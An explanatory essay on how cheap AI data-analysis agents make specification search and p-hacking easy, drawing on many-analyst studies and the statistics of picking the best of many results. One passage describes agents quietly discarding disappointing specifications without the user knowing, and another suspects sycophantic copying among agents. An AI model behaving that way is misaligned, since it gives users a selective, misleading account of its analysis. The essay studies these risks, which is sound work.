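# Cheap AI Data Analysis and the Risk of Choosing Whichever Result Persuades

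## How one dataset can support many answers

Using a dataset to answer a question requires many choices, such as which records to keep, how to measure the outcome, what to adjust for, and which statistical model to fit. Most of these choices have more than one reasonable option, and different options can produce different answers, sometimes opposite ones. Economists and statisticians have worried about this for decades.

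AI analysts have made data analysis cheaper. An *AI analyst* is a language-model agent that writes and runs its own analysis code and reports a conclusion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) spent $1,558 on 450 runs of such agents on stock-market data, or about $3.50 a run. At that price, a company, a campaigner or a scientist can try hundreds of analyses of the same data and show only the one that makes the best case. Every number in that analysis may be correct, but the reader never learns about the others.

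### A small example

Suppose a school district has a dataset of 2,000 pupils, some of whom took after-school tutoring, and wants to know whether tutoring works. "Works" is too vague to compute, so the analyst first needs an *estimand*, the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. Here it might be the average number of points that tutoring adds to a participant's score on the final mathematics exam. A *specification* is one complete set of choices (variables, sample, controls, model, test) that turns the dataset into an estimate. Controls are variables, such as last year's score, that the analyst holds constant to compare similar pupils.

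One specification might give an estimate of 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.9. The interval reflects the uncertainty from having this sample of pupils and not another. If the specification is right, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of samples. The *p-value*, about 0.02 here, is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect and the analysis were fixed in advance. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If tutoring does nothing, the significant result is a *false positive*. The 0.05 threshold limits false positives to 5% of tests where no effect exists, provided the analysis is fixed in advance.

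Now consider six ordinary choices that the district's analyst faces, each with three options.

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as tutored | At least 1 session | At least 5 sessions | At least 10 sessions |
| Pupils who missed the exam | Leave them out | Fill in from last year's score | Fill in from class tests |
| Extreme scores | Keep them | Drop the top and bottom 1% | Cap them at those levels |
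| Controls | Last year's score | Also family income | Also family income and age |
| Comparison group | All untutored pupils | Those in the same school | Those in the same class |
| Period | Latest year | Latest two years | Latest three years |

Six choices with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729 specifications, and a seventh would make 2,187. Another of the 729 might give an estimate of 0.6 points with an interval from −1.4 to 2.6, which is no evidence of an effect. An analyst could defend either result. Requiring ten sessions ensures that the tutored pupils got a meaningful amount of tutoring, while requiring only one avoids selecting the pupils diligent enough to keep coming.

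Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named such choices *researcher degrees of freedom* in *False-Positive Psychology*. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that researchers who measured reaction times handled unusually slow responses in many different ways. Some dropped the slowest 2.5%, others the slowest 10%. Some used a cutoff of 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above the mean, and others used a fixed limit anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them, including the one that produces the hoped-for result.

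### Specification search, p-hacking and forking paths

Three terms describe how the data can influence the choice of specification. The oldest, *specification search*, means trying several specifications and letting their results decide which one to report. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described economists fitting many models, "perhaps thousands", and reporting the one or few they found pleasing. Leamer's earlier book, *Specification Searches* (1978), argued, according to Econlib's *Econometric Con* (2007), that significance tests assume a single model is tested against the data once. When economists try several models and report the one they like best, they understate the uncertainty and exaggerate the significance.

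Leamer's own example was whether the death penalty deters murder. He used 1950 murder rates from 44 American states and a dozen or so variables that might explain them. A regression on all of the variables implied that each additional execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables the model had to include and which it could omit. The "right winger" always kept the punishment variables and treated the rest as optional, and could get estimates from about 23 murders prevented per execution to about 1. Estimates for the "bleeding heart", who always kept only the economic variables, ranged from about 26 murders prevented to about 12 caused. Three of the five researchers could find either that executions prevented murders or that they caused them. Leamer concluded that nobody should believe an inference that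 minor changes in assumptions can reverse.

*P-hacking* is specification search aimed at a statistically significant result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back on their earlier article, recalled that they and many colleagues had readily admitted to dropping outcome measures, experimental conditions or participants to reach significance. Everyone thought this was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong. The three changed their minds when their simulations showed that four common practices, used together, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%.

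*Forking paths* are choices the analyst would have made differently if the data had looked different, even if the analyst ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguished four procedures. Here, $y$ stands for the data, $T$ for the test and $\phi$ for the analyst's choices.

1. $T(y)$: there is only one possible test, and the analyst runs it.
2. $T(y;\phi)$: there are many possible tests, and the analyst picks one before seeing the data.
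3. $T(y;\phi(y))$: the analyst runs one test, but the data influenced which one.
4. $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$: the analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

Researchers accused of running many tests and reporting the best result often reply that they ran only one, but that doesn't show they chose it before seeing the data. Gelman and Loken argued that most of them had run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a math problem when it concerns health care, and Republicans when it concerns the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the researcher can explain that women are more sensitive to context. Both explanations fit the theory, and each would lead to one reasonable test.

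Even a single test can mislead if the analyst chooses it after looking at the data. Suppose the analyst looks at the averages in the tutoring data, sees that the gap between tutored and untutored pupils is wider among girls, and tests the effect on girls. If the gap had been wider among boys, the analyst would have tested boys instead. If tutoring does nothing, the result will be significant whenever *either* group has a large enough gap by chance. That happens in 1 − 0.95² of samples, or nearly 10%, even though the analyst ran one test and reported it honestly.

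A p-value depends partly on analyses that nobody ran. In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association said that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman, who sat on the committee, replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that this was not enough, because readers must also know what the researchers would have done with different data. The problem is worst when effects are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken noted that the number of possible tests would matter much less with a large real effect and a large, clean sample.

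None of this requires an intent to deceive. In a specification search, an analyst runs several specifications and chooses among the results, and Leamer thought such searching "often well intentioned". In p-hacking, the analyst also pursues significance, perhaps without being aware of it. Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right choice together with the wish for a significant result, a combination that leads people to talk themselves into the convenient option. Forking paths can occur without a search or a goal. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, warned that talk of misconduct does harm here because researchers who know they are not cheating conclude that their work is fine.

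### What happens when many teams analyse the same data

If reasonable choices matter as much as these arguments imply, honest analysts working separately should get different answers from the same data. Researchers can check this with a *many-analyst study*, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same dataset.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) had 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card sends a player off the field. The dataset covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, Germany, France and Spain and the 3,147 referees they had met in their careers, which made 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs.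 The teams chose their own methods, commented on one another's plans without seeing the results, and could then revise their own.

The teams reported odds ratios, which are the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. All 29 teams took the number of games into account, but they used 21 different combinations of other control variables.

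The full range of estimates makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, had very wide intervals (the second ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and 20 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.18 and 1.48. Significance was less consistent across teams than the estimates were. Two teams estimated a ratio of 1.21, but only one had a significant result, because its interval ran from 1.20 to 1.21 while the other's ran from 0.97 to 1.46. The team with the wider interval had allowed for the same people appearing in the data repeatedly, and the other team had not.

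Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether differences among the analysts explained the spread in results, and found little evidence that they did. The nine most expert teams reached significance somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much. Plans that other teams rated highly gave a median ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for lower-rated plans. Team leaders' initial beliefs had no significant relation to their results. The analysts also had little reason to hunt for significance, since they knew the project would publish every analysis regardless of its result.

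Some of the spread in results probably arises because the question can be read in more than one way. Asking whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players could mean asking about the raw difference between dark- and light-skinned players, or about the difference between those who are alike in position, age and league. These are two different estimands, and analysts choose between them when they choose which variables to control for. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) point out more generally that teams left to choose their own estimand may seem to disagree when they have measured different quantities.

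Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of spread in results in brain imaging, where data go through many processing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis. In a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022), 73 teams tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy and, as Gao and Xiao recount, disagreed even about the sign of the effect. In that study too, the analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly connected to their results.

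The largest of these studies by number of teams comes from finance. Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams, totaling 343 researchers, the same market data and six hypotheses about how well the market worked. They called the variation in estimates from one team to another the *nonstandard error*. It was about as large as the *standard error*, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. Readers of any single paper see only the standard error, and so perhaps half of the uncertainty. The study took roughly 27 person-years of work, which explains why researchers had so rarely measured nonstandard errors.

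Better research design removes some of these choices. Angrist and Pischke, in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, credited their field's progress since Leamer's critique mainly to real and natural experiments, and much less to checks on how results change with the specification. If the school district had assigned tutoring by lottery, the choice of controls would matter far less. But researchers would still choose the outcome, exclusions and sample size, and Simmons and colleagues needed little more than those choices to produce false positives in randomised experiments.

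### A wrong analysis and a chosen one

An analysis can fail because it contains a mistake. The soccer analysis that treated repeated encounters with the same people as independent is a plausible example, since ignoring the repetition makes the data look more informative than they are. A competent reviewer with the code could find this kind of mistake, and correcting it would change the result.

An analysis can also mislead when every step is sound, if someone picked it for its result. Suppose two people report the same estimate of 2.1 points from the same specification of the tutoring data. One chose the specification beforehand, while the other ran all 729 and kept the most impressive result. A reviewer would find nothing to correct in either report, because the code and the number are identical and don't show how the specification was chosen. Yet the first report is ordinary evidence that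 tutoring helps, while the second shows only that at least one specification in 729 could make it look helpful. Silberzahn and colleagues observed that few editors would accept a paper if the researchers admitted making their analytic choices to get a p-value below 0.05, even if each choice was defensible.

### Who or what does the choosing

The obvious selector is a person, such as Leamer's economist at the computer terminal or a manager who has a hundred AI analysts examine the same sales data and then forwards one report. That person may be dishonest, or may sincerely believe that the specification with the clearest result must be the best.

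An AI system can also select among results without being asked to. Current agents write code, run it, look at the output and revise, and nothing in that loop separates fixing a bug from dropping a specification because its result was disappointing. Bertran and colleagues pointed to theoretical work showing that repeated interaction with a dataset can fit an analysis to chance patterns in the sample, even when each step looks sound. The user may have asked only for an answer, and may not know that the system tried more than one analysis.

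The last selector is a market, in which journals, newspapers or social media choose among results from analysts who did not themselves search for a persuasive one. Psychology journals have long preferred significant results, and Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) explained that when every published result is significant, significance no longer helps a reader tell true findings from false ones. Suppose the 29 teams analyzing the soccer data had worked unknown to one another, and each had *preregistered*, putting its hypothesis and analysis plan on public record before seeing any results. Silberzahn and colleagues noted that preregistration would not have narrowed the spread of their estimates. Journals that accepted only significant findings would have published 20 papers and rejected nine, and a newspaper that wanted the most striking of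 the 20 could have reported an odds ratio of 2.88, more than twice the median. This could have happened even if every team had kept to its plan, because the selection took place after the teams had finished.

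## How many analyses AI can produce, and how varied they are

A user starts an AI analyst by giving it a dataset, a description of the columns and an instruction in ordinary language. In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists describe giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short instruction file on how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In under an hour, they had a twenty-page summary with statistical analyses, charts and the code to reproduce them.

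Given the tutoring data and the question of whether tutoring works, an agent would typically do the following:

1. Open the files, see what the columns contain and look for missing or odd values.
2. Turn the question into something measurable, such as points on the final exam.
3. Write a program that prepares the data, fits a model and prints an estimate.
4. Run the program, read any error message, fix the fault and run it again.
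5. Look at the estimate, then either stop or try another specification.
6. Write a report that gives the estimate and the reasons for the method.

An AI agent that tries another specification after seeing the estimate can end up doing a specification search, and how far this goes depends on how the agent is set up. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, could not share their confidential trading data with a model, so the model wrote its program from a description of the data and they ran it on their own machines. The model had little chance to keep trying specifications until it got a particular result, because it got the program back for repair at most eight times, and only if the program crashed or its output contained missing, infinite or suspicious zero values.

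In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) made searching through specifications part of the task. Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten specifications, logged the code, result and rationale for each, and used everything it had seen so far to decide what to try next. At the end it picked one of the 100 specifications to report.

### What a run costs

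One of those 100-specification runs took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents a specification. At that rate, all 729 specifications of the tutoring data would cost about $12.

The best human comparison is the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues, which took 27 person-years of work. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, an early account of their 150-agent experiment, Gao and Xiao (2026) value that work at about $2.7 million, assuming a salary of $100,000 a year. Their experiment imitated the human study's design and cost about 1/1,700 as much.

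| Work | Output | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, one run | 100 specifications, one of them reported | 15 minutes | $1.68 |
| Gao and Xiao, one first-stage run | One report on six hypotheses | 53 minutes | $3.17 |
| Gao and Xiao, whole experiment | 450 runs: 150 agents, three stages | 25 hours | $1,558 |
| Menkveld and colleagues | 164 human teams, four stages | 27 person-years | About $2.7 million |

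The comparison somewhat understates the cost of the AI analyses, because $1,558 covers only the use of the models and not the time of the two researchers who built the experiment. But most of that work was needed only once, and later users can copy the setup. For a second project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents estimate 62,409 specifications for 324 finance papers. When they assessed ten other published papers the same way, the median cost was $56 a paper. Human teams in a separate replication project had needed an average of 13 working days to reproduce one article and check its robustness.

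### 150 agents and one stock-market dataset

Cheap runs would matter less if they all gave the same answer. To test whether they do, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) about 7 billion rows of data, covering ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Each agent worked in an isolated environment; in trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied one another's work. Every agent tested whether six features of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024 and estimated the average change per year.

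In the table, the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the 150 estimates. The last column gives the share of the variance in the estimates explained by the most influential single choice.

| Feature of the market | Median estimate (% a year) | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
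| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized spread (what whoever posted the price earns on a trade) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far trading moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

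The clearest case is trading volume, where 90 agents added up the dollars traded and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both groups were right, because the fund's price rose and the dollar value traded grew even though fewer shares changed hands. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the p-values. Estimates from agents that chose the same measure hardly differed, with an interquartile range of 0.25 points or less.

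The agents were asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed, with no definition of volume, so much of this disagreement is about which quantity to estimate. The instructions did define the quoted spread, and every agent found that it had narrowed.

Some of the choices that affected results look too small to mention in a paper. One way to measure efficiency is autocorrelation, the extent to which one price change predicts the next. Agents that kept its sign got a median trend of −0.6% a year, while agents that took its absolute value got +1.6%. The trends can differ in direction because a move from −0.1 to 0 is an increase in autocorrelation but a decrease in its absolute value.

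A single choice explained 95% of the variance for volume, the highest share among the six hypotheses, but for three others no single choice explained more than 21%. For volatility, that low share is probably misleading. Splitting the agents by whether they used logarithms reduces the interquartile range from 0.54 to 0.12 or less within each group, so a few outlying estimates may account for most of the remaining variance. But for efficiency and realized spread, agents that made the same main choice still produced substantially different estimates.

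### What reviews and top-rated reports changed

In the second stage, two AI reviewers, one per model, scored every report and criticized its methods. The agents then revised their work, and 42% changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved toward the median and 36% moved away from it.

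Among the human teams, feedback cut the spread by 47%. That figure covers all four stages of the human study, including one in which teams read the best papers, so it doesn't show that human reviewers do better than AI reviewers.

In the third stage, each agent received the five reports with the highest review scores and could revise again. Many estimates then converged, and where they did, the interquartile range among agents using the same kind of measure fell by 80–99%. For efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the top reports' measure, the variance ratio, which also tests whether prices follow a random walk. But the overall spread grew for efficiency and volatility, because the top reports introduced options that only some agents adopted.

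In the volume results, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Copying a highly rated report can be sensible if the rating reflects a better method, but if one measure were better, most switches should have been to that measure. Gao and Xiao call this "agreement on whom to copy rather than on what is correct" and suspect *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to go along with views they are shown. The experiment didn't test that cause directly, but it does show that a group of agents can converge without establishing which measure is better.

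### Do AI analysts use fewer methods than people?

In the finance task, all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend. None computed relative changes from one period to the next, as 58% of the human teams in the original study had. Gao and Xiao concede that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have favored a trend line.

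Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, 158 times on the original data from the human study, 720 million trades in European stock-index futures, with the same instructions the human teams had received. All 158 runs fitted a trend line, compared with about 36% of the human teams. Since most people read the same instructions and did something else, the wording can't fully explain the model's choice. The model also skipped optional data cleaning. It never trimmed or capped extreme values, which 34% of human teams did for the efficiency hypothesis, and it never dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day, which 24% did. Three other OpenAI models made broadly similar choices.

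The AI analyses used a narrower set of methods, but their estimates did not always vary less. Huang and colleagues report that AI estimates were generally less dispersed than human ones. This holds for the range containing the middle 80% of estimates, which was smaller for AI on five of the six hypotheses. The interquartile range, however, was smaller on only three, equal on one and larger on two. The AI estimates also centered on different values from the human ones on some of the harder questions. For example, the median estimated trend in market efficiency was −0.2% a year for the model and −1.1% for the human teams.

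Huang and colleagues call such departures "AI errors" but take no position on who was right. In one case the model was probably right, because it never used relative changes, and averaging those can mislead. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1 changes by +100% and then −50%, which averages to +25% even though the quantity ended where it began. Scaling daily averages up to a full year magnifies this distortion.

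Evidence from social science seems to point the other way. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the question that Breznau and colleagues had set for 73 human teams: does more immigration reduce public support for social policy? They compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more varied.

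Each specification was coded on 174 possible decisions. The similarity of two specifications is the number of decisions both used divided by the number that at least one used. The median similarity between pairs was about 0.45 for human specifications and for Claude Code's, but 0.70 for Codex's. Codex produced about as many specifications as people did, but they were much more uniform. Claude Code produced three times as many as people did, but they were no more varied than people's, and 35% of them had an exact duplicate.

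The agents also varied different parts of the analysis than people did. Claude Code routinely switched between types of regression, and its plans often included rerunning the analysis with one country left out at a time, a check that was in no human plan. But half of its runs used the same set of 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Both agents rarely included Eastern Europe. This narrowness matters because the choice of countries had caused much of the disagreement among human teams. No agent's specification matched a human one on all 174 decisions.

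The two lines of research reached different results partly because they measured different things. The finance studies collected one estimate per hypothesis from each agent, and an agent asked for one estimate gives the one it produces by default. The immigration study counted every specification in each run, including robustness checks. AI analysts therefore seem to choose from a narrow range of analyses by default but to be capable of a much wider range. In the project on 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao had agents list every analytic choice and its options, and the median paper yielded 26 choices with 215 options in total. The narrow defaults don't prevent a deliberate search, because someone looking for a particular result can ask for such a list or tell the agent to count shares instead of dollars.

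### When agreement is only a shared habit

Narrow defaults are mainly a danger to honest users. Suppose the school district asks 150 agents whether tutoring works, and 140 find that it does. If all 150 left out the pupils who missed the exam, because the model usually does, the district has tested that choice only once, even though the support looks overwhelming.

A standard formula shows how quickly the value of extra analyses disappears. If the errors of any two analyses have correlation $\rho$ and all are equally variable, the average of $n$ analyses is as precise as the average of

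$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 150 analyses are worth about nine. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth about two, and running a thousand more would barely help.

Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 Codex agents. Thirty-four of them measured trading volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. The other agent measured it in dollars and found growth of 5.8% a year. Ninety of the 150 Claude agents had also used dollars and found almost the same growth, but a user who saw only the Codex reports might dismiss the one that differed.

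Mixing models can expose some of the choices that a single model makes by default. Sonnet agents measured efficiency with autocorrelation 87% of the time, while Opus agents always used the variance ratio, so running both would at least show that there is a choice of measure. It would not have exposed the alternative to a trend line, because none of the 150 Claude agents or 158 GPT-5.2 runs tried it.

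### How many researchers use coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but 6% or less in public health, communication and education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Among the users, 97% had AI write code to analyze data.

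These figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic sells the most popular of these tools and recruited respondents by offering access to it, which probably attracted enthusiasts. But the survey did not count people who used agents only through desktop apps, and it is now nine months old in a field that changes quickly. Users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. They may also have been more productive before they started using agents.

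Wider use of AI analysis can create a selection problem even if no one is searching for a particular result. Brookings describes a future in which hundreds of researchers use AI agents to analyze the same dataset, raising the odds that one of them finds a pattern in pure noise, which it calls "collective p-hacking".

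## The arithmetic of picking the best of many

Suppose tutoring has no effect, and analysts keep testing it, each time on a fresh sample of pupils. With a significance threshold $\alpha$ of 0.05, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If the tests are independent, all $k$ of them avoid one with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

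The chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 tests and 99.4% for 100, and it passes 50% at the 14th test. On average, half of these false positives would make tutoring look harmful. Someone who wants tutoring to look helpful has a 2.5% chance per test, and needs 28 tests for an even chance of getting such a result.

The best result also gets bigger as the number of tests grows. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a *z-score*, and when there is no effect, z-scores follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one draw falls below $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ the height of the curve there. The largest of $k$ draws is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^k$. Its expected value is therefore

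$$m_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The standard error in the tutoring example was about 0.92 points. The best of 100 independent tests of useless tutoring would thus show an average gain of 2.3 points, more than the 2.1 points that looked like good evidence earlier.

### Specifications that share the same data

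Running 100 specifications on one dataset is not like drawing 100 fresh samples. If the tutored pupils in the sample happened to have a good day at the exam, nearly every specification will show a gain. A simple model splits each z-score into two kinds of luck:

$$z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\;C+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E_i$$

Here $C$ is the luck that all specifications share, $E_i$ is the luck unique to specification $i$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two specifications. A searcher can pick a specification with a large $E_i$ but cannot change $C$, so the expected maximum falls from $m_k$ to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the multiplier is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.316.

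| Tries | Expected largest z-score, independent | Expected largest z-score, ρ = 0.9 | Chance of a false positive, independent | Chance of a false positive, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 40% | 13% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.02 | Nearly 100% | 33% |

At this correlation, trying a thousand specifications helps the searcher less than running ten independent tests would. But the false-positive rate after 100 tries is still more than four times the nominal 5%.

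Simmons and colleagues used simulations to show how quickly a few ordinary choices raise the chance of a false positive, even when the analyses overlap. They generated 15,000 samples with no true effect, each starting with 20 participants per group, and counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 0.05 level.

| What the researcher could vary | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
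| A. Use either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Combining these options in every possible way would give 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses, but about 18 independent tests would produce the same 60.7% false-positive rate. With all four choices open, a stricter threshold of 0.01 still gave a false-positive rate of 21.5%.

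Simmons and colleagues also did this with real participants. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. When the analysis adjusted for fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than the others (p = 0.040).

The correlation between specifications varies with the question and the choices. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by the blogger dyb, summarises a working paper by the statistician Nic Fishman and the economist Gabriel Sekeres that estimates it. Across about 100 economics papers, the correlation between one specification's result and the next was about 0.15. That number is not directly comparable with the 0.9 above, because results can also differ for reasons other than luck.

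### What more data cannot fix

Two specifications can disagree because of *sampling error*, the luck of the draw, or because they measure different things or use different controls. Only the second kind of difference would remain if the district had data on every pupil who ever lived. The estimate from specification $i$ is then

$$\text{estimate}_i=\theta+S_i+D_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect, $S_i$ is sampling error and $D_i$ is the lasting difference due to the specification. If the standard error is $s$, and the $D_i$ vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the best of $k$ estimates exceeds the truth by an average of

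$$m_k\sqrt{(1-\rho)\,s^2+\tau^2}$$

More data reduces $s$ but does not change $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is half a point in the tutoring example and $\rho$ is 0.9. With 2,000 pupils, the best of 100 specifications overstates the effect by about 1.45 points. With 200,000 pupils, it still overstates the effect by about 1.26 points, but the standard error falls to 0.09. Tutoring that has no effect would then appear to work, with an estimate about 14 standard errors above zero.

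The normal distribution is only a convenience here, because real specifications come from a finite list and a search cannot find a value above the largest $D_i$ on that list. The basic problem does not depend on the distribution being normal. In the stock-market experiment, dollar volume and share volume trended in opposite directions even with billions of rows of data.

Adding more studies has the same limitation as adding more pupils. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models a research field in which AI increases the number of studies of each question. The extra studies average out only errors that are uncorrelated between studies. The bias from discarding disappointing results does not depend on how many studies there are. Discarding low results also narrows the range of published results, so the literature looks more precise as it becomes more biased.

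### Choosing the most persuasive report

People who choose among analyses often want the one that will convince an audience, which may not be the one with the largest estimate or the smallest p-value. Suppose each report has a persuasiveness score $P=Q+A$. Quality, $Q$, is how well the analysis answers the question. Appeal, $A$, is everything else that makes it convincing, such as a striking number or a simple story. $Q$ and $A$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q=1$ and $\sigma_A=2$.

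The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or 2.24. Selecting the best of $k$ by score raises quality and appeal in proportion to their shares of the score's variance:

$$\text{gain in } Q=m_k\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_A^2}},\qquad \text{gain in } A=m_k\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_A^2}}$$

The most persuasive of 1,000 reports is 1.45 above average in quality and 5.80 above average in appeal. Choosing by quality alone would have picked a report 3.24 above average in quality, so choosing by persuasiveness gains less than half as much quality as it could have. A reader who mistakes the whole score for quality will overrate the chosen report by 5.80, compared with 2.75 if it had been chosen from only ten.

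Selection can also make quality worse. If quality and appeal have correlation $r$, the gain in quality becomes

$$m_k\frac{\sigma_Q^2+r\,\sigma_Q\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_A^2+2r\,\sigma_Q\sigma_A}}$$

This is negative when $r$ is below $-\sigma_Q/\sigma_A$, which is −0.5 in the example. At a correlation of −0.75, the most persuasive of 1,000 reports is 1.15 below average in quality, and searching through more reports lowers the quality further. This can happen only if appeal varies more than quality does, since a correlation cannot be less than −1.

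A correlation this negative would require that flaws often make a report more convincing. Some flaws do, such as the one that gave a soccer team its implausibly narrow interval. No one has measured how common such flaws are among the analyses a searcher would consider.

### How price decides when the search stops

A rational analyst keeps trying as long as the expected gain from another try exceeds its cost. Suppose tutoring does nothing and a significant result is worth $V$ to the analyst. Another independent try succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the significance threshold, so it is worth making if it costs less than $\alpha V$. If $V$ is \$10,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, that limit is \$500.

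At a significance threshold of 0.05, searching for a significant result is profitable only if each analysis costs less than $500. An analysis that takes a researcher a week costs more than that, so the analyst has no reason to try a second one. A specification in the experiment by Miao and colleagues cost less than two cents, which makes it profitable to continue until something is significant. A reader can then learn little from a p-value below 0.05 except that the analyst kept looking. Tightening the threshold to 0.005 lowers the limit to $50, which is still far above two cents. The threshold would have to be about 0.000002 to make the search unprofitable.

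Searching for the largest result has diminishing returns. If the best z-score so far is $b$, one more independent try improves it by an average of $\varphi(b)-b\,[1-\Phi(b)]$, which is 0.0085 when $b$ is 2 and 0.0004 when $b$ is 3. A searcher who values each unit of improvement at $1,000 would stop near 2 if a try costs $8.50 and near 3.8 if it costs two cents. This 425-fold drop in price less than doubles the best z-score, but moves the result from barely significant to apparently beyond doubt.

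Low prices matter only if there are enough defensible options to try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) treats the risk of specification search as dependent on both the cost per try and the number of such options. Experiments that use AI agents as subjects are at high risk on both counts, since a new trial takes seconds and costs cents, and researchers can vary the model, the prompt wording and the scoring method. To illustrate, the paper simulates 2,430 specifications of a single experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand.

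### A threshold that allows for the search

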